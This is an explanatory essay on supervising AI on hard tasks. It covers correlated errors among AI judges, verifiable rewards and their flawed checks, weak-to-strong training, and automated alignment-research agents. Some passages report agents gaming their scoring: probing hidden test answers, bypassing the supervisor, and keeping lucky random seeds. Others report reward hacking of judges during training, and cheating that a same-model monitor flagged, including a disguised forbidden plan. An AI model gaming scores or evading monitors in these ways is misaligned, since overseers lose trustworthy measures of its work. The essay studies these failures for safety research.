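A preference for a confident style is harder to measure, because better answers often sound more confident too. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) offers indirect evidence from two judges that marked answers to riddles from many cultures. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of such answers from GPT-5.5. They were most lenient with the strongest models, perhaps because those models' wrong answers sound plausible or come closer to being right. Wen and colleagues showed that people are vulnerable to plausible errors too.

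The same judges were too strict with unexpected answers. Each rejected 25–29% of answers that people considered valid but different from the standard one, compared with about 5% of those that people marked simply as correct. On a hard task, where the best answer may be unexpected, this mistake could matter more than a preference for longer answers.

### How far AI judges share errors with one another

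Developers often try to correct for the errors of individual judges by taking a majority vote of several. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority is right on about 94% of items. If they always err together, the majority is right on only 80%, the same as a single judge. Unanimity is also weaker evidence of a correct answer when judges err together, because all five are then wrong on 1 item in 5, compared with about 1 in 3,000 when their errors are unrelated.

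Real panels fall in between. Researchers summarise them with an effective number of judges, which comes from the statistics of surveys:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Their ρ was 0.391, so the effective number was 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.6.

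All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9% of those. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge scored 71.8%. In these tests "right" meant agreeing with the majority of 100 people, so in some of the shared errors the models may just have read an ambiguous sentence differently from most people. But the nine judges were also worth about 2 independent judges on the pairs with a known better answer. Kohli estimates that panels of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the sentence tasks, though the comparison favours people because people's answers were used as the key.

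Kim and colleagues studied much larger collections of models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some of this overlap would occur with any judges, because one wrong option is usually more tempting than the others. But the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company or were similar in size.

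Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Their measure, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

These models are now old, but recent ones show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of comparisons with known better answers. The judges were right on 91–93% of the pairs, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and the three together were worth 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of the pairs, an error overlap 7.7 times the independent rate means about 20 shared errors in 400 pairs instead of 2 or 3.

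Faulty labels could explain part of this result. If the answer key is wrong on eight pairs, all the judges that get those pairs right will appear to make the same eight errors. When Hossain and colleagues added random label errors to a test of ten smaller judges, the correlation hardly changed. But the smaller judges made so many mistakes that a few faulty labels would barely affect the correlation, so the check is weaker evidence about the strongest judges.

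Different kinds of judge can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted verdict but writes no reasoning. The judges assessed essays, chatbot replies, conversations and other work using the same rubrics. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were unrelated. On one set of chatbot replies, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, averaging 0.66 and 0.31 respectively on a version of kappa. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics did not state, so some of these "errors" may be differences in standards.

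### Whether AI judges are right where people are wrong

For hard tasks, the overlap between AI and human errors matters more than the overlap among AI judges' errors, but few studies measure it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* measures it on 3,957 items with known answers, covering facts, deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right on 62.5% of the items, and Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%.

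An AI judge is most needed on the items people get wrong. People were wrong on 37.5% of items, and Sonnet was right on 41% of those (15.5 of the 37.5 percentage points). *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) allows the same calculation for judgements of research. It compares the majority verdict of experts with that of several models trained for the task.

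| Task | AI right when people were right | AI right when people were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related items, Claude Sonnet | 80% | 41% |
| Social science research, specially trained models | 65% | 62% |

Among the safety-related items, the judge was about half as reliable on the ones people got wrong. It would still correct many human mistakes, but its overall accuracy greatly overstates its accuracy on those items. The researchers left out datasets that were easy for current models, so the figures probably understate how well Sonnet does on ordinary work.

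The result for research is more encouraging. The models did almost equally well whether or not the experts were right, so the two groups' errors were nearly unrelated. However, the comparison covers only 89 items. The models were also trained on records of what institutions had valued, so if the answer key comes from similar records, the models had training for this test that the experts lacked.

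Adding a person to an AI judge may help more than adding a second AI judge. On the safety-related items, the correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini. The advantage shrinks when people see the AI's answers first. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, but groups who had seen up to three candidate answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time. The study did not assign people to these conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed.

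AI judges can make different mistakes from people and still be unreliable. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of things like damaged goods from AI-generated ones. The models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but they caught an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best image generators. People did no better than guessing on that generator's images. Human and AI errors were largely unrelated, while the four models' errors were strongly correlated with one another.

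On some tasks that people find hard, AI judges clearly do better. CriticGPT caught more of the bugs planted in programs than experienced contractors did, and the AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested was more accurate than human raters. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) covers a task that most people cannot judge at all, translation from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. A panel of AI judges found 93% of the major errors that the study's author had identified in 500 items, but the author agreed with only 73% of the errors the panel called major. The author was the only expert who labeled the errors, and some passages allow more than one reading.

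Results on mathematics are harder to interpret. RewardBench includes mathematical problems, but a judge that can recognise a correct answer by solving a known problem may still miss the flaw in a long new proof. To test whether a judge can find such flaws in manuscripts like those OpenAI published, someone must first establish which proofs are wrong, through formal checking or months of expert reading.

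### What happens when a model trains against a judge

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to how it will perform in training. The model being trained produces many answers and learns to repeat those that score well, so mistakes the judge rarely makes at first can become common.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a model's answers has a feature that makes the judge overrate it by one point. A developer who tests the judge on 500 ordinary answers has a 61% chance of seeing none of them. With the light penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), a one-point lead multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. If all the other answers score equally, the overrated ones grow from 0.1% of the model's output to about 96%.

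*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this happening with small judges. The researchers trained models against two kinds of judge with 1.7 billion parameters, one that reasoned before scoring and one that did not, then scored the trained models with a much larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. All the trained models eventually received very high scores from their own judges. The larger model's scores fell to a very low level for models trained with non-reasoning judges, but peaked higher and then declined less for those trained with reasoning judges.

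A developer with a better judge could therefore stop training near the peak. On a hard task there may be no better judge, and the training score can't show when to stop because it keeps rising past the peak. A second judge can detect reward hacking only if it does not share the weakness that the model has learned to exploit. The larger judge in this experiment was also an AI, so it would have missed any exploit that worked on both judges.

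*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to help developers screen AI judges before training starts. It examines which published weaknesses of AI judges a model exploits when it trains against a particular judge. Such screening can find only the kinds of flaw that someone has already described, but a model may discover new ones during training.

### What the remedies change

Using judges from different companies does less than developers might hope. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies, and 0.40 among three versions of Gemini. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude and Gemini. Combining strong judges with weak ones made the errors of a panel more independent, but did not always improve its verdicts:

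| Judges tested on 400 RewardBench pairs | Average accuracy | Effective number | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small, openly available models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

On 300 pairs about safety, the mixed panel did best, judging 71.3% correctly, compared with 68.0% for a panel of the three strongest judges. But those three averaged 71% individually, so a developer would have gained almost nothing by using the mixed panel instead of one of them. Kohli also tried other ways of counting votes, such as weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating their error rates, but the reliable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one whose judges made independent errors.

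Reasoning before judging has a clearer benefit in training, where it made reward hacking less severe, but it has not made judges' errors more independent. When Kohli asked the nine judges to reason step by step, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli's judges were mostly older models, but Rao and Callison-Burch still found shared errors when they gave recent judges more reasoning effort or replaced them with more expensive models from the same companies.

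Tools should in principle help more, because a search result or a program's output adds evidence from outside the model. The fact-checker in the study by Jain and colleagues had a search engine. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, people who saw candidate answers from a model without search did 26 points worse on one set of factual questions than people without help. Neither study isolates the effect of search or shows whether judges with tools make fewer of the same mistakes. A search engine could also create a shared error if every judge finds the same false page.

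Gunjal and colleagues showed that rubrics improve the training signal, but a judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch gave judges identical rubrics and found that the judges made many of the same mistakes, whether they read the criteria one at a time or all together. They also calculated that having Jev judge first and pass its uncertain verdicts to a language model would raise accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even if the cut-off for uncertainty were chosen using the correct answers. The gain was limited because the language models were mostly wrong on the same judgments as Jev.

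Items with known answers do not improve a judge by themselves, but they are the only remedy here that directly tests whether the judge is right where people are wrong. They also show which judges are wrong on the same items. Hossain and colleagues used 100 human-labelled examples from each of eight factual datasets to choose between ordinary majority voting and more elaborate methods. Ordinary voting did best every time, so the examples were mainly useful for measuring the judges.

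A small test set gives only a rough measurement of shared errors. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors correlate as strongly as those of the leading models, 100 items will contain about five shared errors, too few to show much of a pattern. On a hard task, the correct answers must also come from a source other than ordinary human judgement, such as a planted flaw or a formal check. A judge that does well on such items may still fail on questions that nobody has settled.

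## Whether training on checkable tasks carries over to the rest

Automatic checks avoid the errors that people and AI judges share, because no person or model has to judge each output. But most tasks that are hard to supervise have no such check. Supporters of automation hope that a model trained on tasks with checks, or on the imperfect labels of a weaker supervisor, will also improve at tasks that nobody can reliably judge.

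### How verifiable rewards work

To train a model on mathematics with verifiable rewards, a developer needs a set of problems with known answers. The model writes a solution, and a program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the solutions that passed. For programming tasks, the program runs unit tests instead of comparing answers.

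If a model attempts a problem eight times and passes twice, the average reward is 0.25. One common method subtracts that average from each attempt's reward, so a passing attempt counts as +0.75 and a failing one as −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is one reason developers pay experts for tasks that models solve only some of the time.

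In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model in this way on 5,000 competition problems. Training ran for 60 rounds of 1,024 solutions, so 5,000 known answers were enough to score about 61,000 solutions without a person or an AI judge having to read any of them.

In fields such as economics and history, the same answer can be worded in many ways. Yin and colleagues therefore used a small language model to decide whether the final answer from the model being trained matched the known answer. This again relies on an AI's judgement, but comparing two answers is much easier than deciding which of two essays is better.

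### Mistakes in the checks

People still write the problems, answers and tests, and they make mistakes. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems with known answers. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs, and uses unit tests to check the fixes. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on an audit of 138 problems from the benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had picked the problems most likely to be faulty, but even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would be affected.

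Such mistakes do more harm when they reward wrong answers than when they reject correct ones. If the answer key for a mathematics problem contains a misprint, correct solutions score 0, but few wrong solutions match the misprint, so the main harm is that the problem is wasted. If the key contains a mistake that is easy to make, some solutions will match it and the model will learn to repeat it. Tests that are too lenient also reward bad work, as happened when Wen, Zhong and colleagues based the reward for programs on only the two simplest tests.

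One advantage of automatic checks is that people can correct them once for everyone. After Epoch repaired a FrontierMath problem, every later test of every model used the better version. A developer who finds a bias in an AI judge usually can't remove it by editing one line.

Formal proof checking is the strictest check available. If a program such as Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and previously proved results, even if the argument looks strange or badly organised to a mathematician.

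The proof checker cannot determine whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone states a theorem about even prime numbers and requires them to be greater than 2. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows, and the checker will accept a valid proof that all such numbers are divisible by 7. A contradiction of this kind can be hard to notice in a long formal statement. A person has to compare the statement with the intended claim, which is much less work than checking the proof but requires expertise in both the subject and the formal language. The written proof may also differ from the one the computer checked, as OpenAI's manuscripts showed. Most claims that matter in alignment have no agreed formal statement.

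### Learning from a weaker supervisor

When developers can't check the answers to a task, they have to rely on labels that may be wrong. In weak-to-strong training, a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable supervisor. Researchers usually use a small model as the supervisor, to represent people supervising a model more capable than themselves. They choose tasks with known answers, hide the answers during training, and then use them to measure the result.

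The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels, "supervisor" is the supervisor's accuracy, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the same model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. If the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, the PGR is 0.

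In weak-to-strong training, a student model can do better than its weaker supervisor if the supervisor's mistakes have no pattern. Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong at random. The student cannot predict which ones, so the best it can do is learn the rule behind the other 80%, and it may then answer almost every question correctly. But if the supervisor always prefers the more confident answer, the student can learn that rule just as easily and will copy the mistake. Human mistakes on hard-to-supervise tasks are systematic in this way, so weak-to-strong training most needs testing on those tasks.

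Burns and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. They trained GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 on standard language tasks (*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2026). According to *Trust Functions* (2026), models trained this way in the early work still did worse than models trained on correct labels. The same paper says that confident but wrong labels can derail training when the new data differ from the data the supervisor learned from.

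*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested such changes of data directly. Reward models with 8 billion parameters, the students, were trained on labels from supervisor models with 1 to 1.7 billion. Each student was then tested on new comparisons from the same collection and on other collections about the same quality, such as harmlessness. In one case the student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the collection used in training but by only 0.52 on another. Le and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping the student's internal representations close to those it had before training, but one student still did worse than its supervisor on an unfamiliar collection.

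They also obtained a PGR of more than 1,500% for a student whose transfer score on another collection was slightly negative. A PGR can be misleadingly large when the supervisor and the ceiling have nearly equal scores. If the supervisor scores 70.0%, the ceiling 70.1% and the student 71.5%, the PGR is 1.5/0.1, or 1,500%, for a gain of 1.5 percentage points. A PGR is therefore informative only if the supervisor's and ceiling's scores are well apart and the test includes unfamiliar data.

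The most accurate supervisor does not always train the best student. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that a simplified student takes on only part of its supervisors' errors, and that which part depends on the student. Two panels of AI judges with the same accuracy and the same overlap in their errors could therefore produce students of different quality. The effective number of judges in a panel describes only the panel's votes, so a developer who trains on them also has to test the resulting model.

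### Automated researchers with a score to improve

PGR measures progress on an alignment problem as a single number. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether AI agents could raise that number on their own. In the main task, a student model with 4 billion parameters learned from a supervisor model with half a billion to pick the better of two chatbot answers.

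Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results on a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 after 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

Many of the methods were simple. One recovered 68% of the gap by training the student first on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then on all of them with smaller adjustments. The more elaborate methods mostly estimated when the supervisor was likely to be wrong, for example by comparing its labels with the strong model's own predictions. These methods depend on the strong model already having learned a good deal about the right answer.

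The agents also tried to game the scoring, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and used that instead of the supervisor's labels.
- In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made both the supervisor and the student unnecessary.
- Some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time. If the score rose, the new prediction was correct.
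- Some trained many models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and kept the luckiest.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified these entries. But the agents could submit as many predictions as they liked, so even honest work gradually fitted the test data. Results on other data are a better measure of the methods. The researchers adjusted the best method's settings but not its design, and it had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. Another of the agents' methods reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse than its supervisor on programming.

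The results were disappointing when the researchers tried one method at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which could be due to chance. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in their fuller account that it had recovered 78% of the gap in the small experiment, not 97%. They suspect that they drew out the larger model's opinion too crudely, by asking only for a one-letter choice. The comparison with people also has a weakness, because two researchers tuning known methods for a week had far fewer attempts than nine agents inventing new ones for 800 hours.

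Anthropic chose this problem partly because a general solution could help with fuzzy tasks. If a method reliably got good judgements from a strong model using only weak labels, developers could use it to train models to evaluate research. Those evaluations could then guide automated researchers on problems with no score. This requires the method to work on tasks unlike those where the agents found it, and the results so far from mathematics, programming and the production test are mixed.

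### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic had also been automating safety training on a smaller scale. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that starts from one example of bad behaviour, invents similar requests and innocent ones that resemble them, and trains the model on suitable answers. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model's failure rate on an existing sycophancy test fell from 68% to 42%.

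In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents more freedom in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one failure at a time, such as deception, sycophancy or hallucination, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. They could not copy answers from a stronger model.

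On each benchmark, a method was scored by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven improvement. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would have an ordinary average of 57% but a geometric mean of 40%. The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

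These gains carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw, for all ten failures. They also mostly appeared in conversations with Petri, the automated auditing tool, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because training against only one produced no general improvement. This is good evidence that gains on some measured behaviour transfer to other measured behaviour of the same kind.

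For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method did better than the best human proposal on all seven failures the researchers covered. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and reported the best, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the distance and the researchers 20%. The researchers' figure is an average over six people, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

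In another experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 30 groups of agents a starting idea from an experienced person and let another 30 groups choose their own. The two sets did about equally well, so the human ideas gave the agents no clear advantage on this kind of problem.

A monitor, also based on Claude Opus 4.8, flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. One of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported method. The monitor may have missed other cases, because it was the same model as the agents and could share their errors about what counts as cheating.

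The check for side effects rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general ability, but with 200 to 300 questions per test, it could miss a drop of 10 points. The reported methods made models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was statistically significant, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in every case.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the early version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model, which had far more extensive production training. Sonnet 5 was optimizing this same audit score, so the result lacks the independent test that the main experiment had.

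The researchers restrict their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or audits can measure. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. The researchers did not test whether the improvements last through further reinforcement learning on other tasks. They also suggest that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation.

### How far the gains reach fuzzy tasks

Most of these experiments tested transfer between tasks with measurable results. Yin and colleagues tested whether training with automatic checks also makes a model better at open-ended conversation. They started from a 4-billion-parameter base model and varied only the prompts and the source of the reward. The conversation scores are the percentage of comparisons an AI judge decided in the model's favor on two sets of test prompts.

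| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics problems, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many fields, checked against known answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics problems, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

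Training on mathematics with an automatic check also improved conversation. On AlpacaEval it produced 45% of the gain that chat training achieved, and on Arena-Hard it produced 71%. But a model trained on 46 times as many checked questions scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as the model trained on 5,000 mathematics problems.

Almost any training that rewards complete answers should help a base model in conversation, so part of the early gain may not come from transfer of skill. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts brought the AlpacaEval score to 34.8, about the level that training on checkable tasks reached. Raising it further required both open-ended prompts and a reward model trained on preferences.

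The order of training also mattered. When Yin and colleagues added mathematics training after chat training, the AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. Training on mathematics first and chat second kept the mathematics gains and added most of the conversation gains.

Transfer worked better in the opposite direction. Chat training with a reward model improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did, even though it used no known answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may already reward correct reasoning to some extent. They repeated the main comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model. A newer AI judge gave lower scores but ranked the models in the same order. Nobody tested whether people would agree with the judges. People can judge ordinary conversation, though it is fuzzy, so even full transfer would not have shown that the method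 works on tasks that are hard to supervise.

Another approach uses an AI judge where no check is available. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a model on creative writing by having a judge compare two pieces according to principles the judge writes itself. The paper reports competitive results on writing benchmarks. It presents the method as bringing verifiable rewards to tasks without them, but the reward is still an AI's opinion, as it is with rubrics.

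Leike's account of Anthropic's work in 2025 is more discouraging. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that his team doesn't really know why it made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If so, training that improves a model's reasoning would have little effect on them.

If that guess is right, the failure is weaker evidence against transfer than it seems. Training on checkable tasks could still help with tasks that clearly take reasoning, such as judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion, but nobody has reliable labels for those. Researchers would have been testing on tasks they could measure, which were not the ones they cared about. However, Leike offers only a guess and has not published the experiments behind it.

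A commenter on his post gives a reason to expect transfer to get worse. Models can now connect checkable work to fuzzier judgement because people have written about both. Mathematicians, for instance, publish explanations along with their proofs. As models go beyond what people can do, there will be fewer such examples, and preference labels will have to take their place. The argument is plausible, but no experiment has tested it.

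### Research without a score

The agents in Anthropic's studies always had a measure of how well they were doing. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without one. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when a model for tables of data is given inputs unlike those it was trained on. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors then graded the results, a method Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation.

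The agents ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed computers and produced complete manuscripts. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction had expected errors that the agents could not resolve. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned them too soon, and presented the failures as findings. One author called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success. In the study of personas, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

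The agents used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that outperformed the researchers' proposals in August. The two studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, since people in one could not revise their ideas and the authors in the other had spent months on their question. Still, the model did well when it could measure each attempt and poorly when it had to decide what counted as a good answer. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, so the agents seem to have failed through poor judgement.

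Models may soon have better judgement. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same objections as the authors. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. If AI reviewers can recognise poor research, developers could use their reviews as a training signal. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive. Another AI reviewer, from outside the project, had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

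Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave similar results, but more capable models have appeared since. The study is evidence that models' engineering skill can exceed their research judgement, but weaker evidence that this gap will last. It also cannot show what caused the gap, because it did not vary how the models were trained.

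### An experiment that would show transfer

To test transfer, researchers could vary the training, as Yin and colleagues did, and measure the result on open-ended research. They would train one copy of a model further on mathematics and programming with automatic checks, and give another copy the same amount of training on ordinary chat prompts. Both copies would then write papers on unpublished research questions, and the original authors would grade them without knowing which copy wrote each paper. The researchers would also include some papers by people, so that graders could not assume an AI had written everything.

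Better grades might only show that the extra training made the papers more convincing, so the researchers would need other checks. They could plant serious flaws in some papers to see how often graders miss them. They could also require each paper to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run yet, and run those experiments after the grading. If the copy with checked training got better grades but its predictions came true no more often, it would have learned to persuade. If its predictions also came true more often, its research judgement would probably have improved.

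If the copy with checked training really wrote the better paper 65% of the time, the experiment would need about 85 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from luck. With two papers per question at $3,000 each, model use alone could cost about $510,000. Each question would also need an author willing to spend days grading.

Even this design requires questions that are eventually answered. For questions that may never be, researchers would have to extrapolate, for example by comparing predictions they can test within a week with those that take a year to test. If the advantage from training held steady as the wait grew longer, developers would have a reason to expect some benefit on unanswered questions, but they would have little reason to rely on it there if it faded within months.
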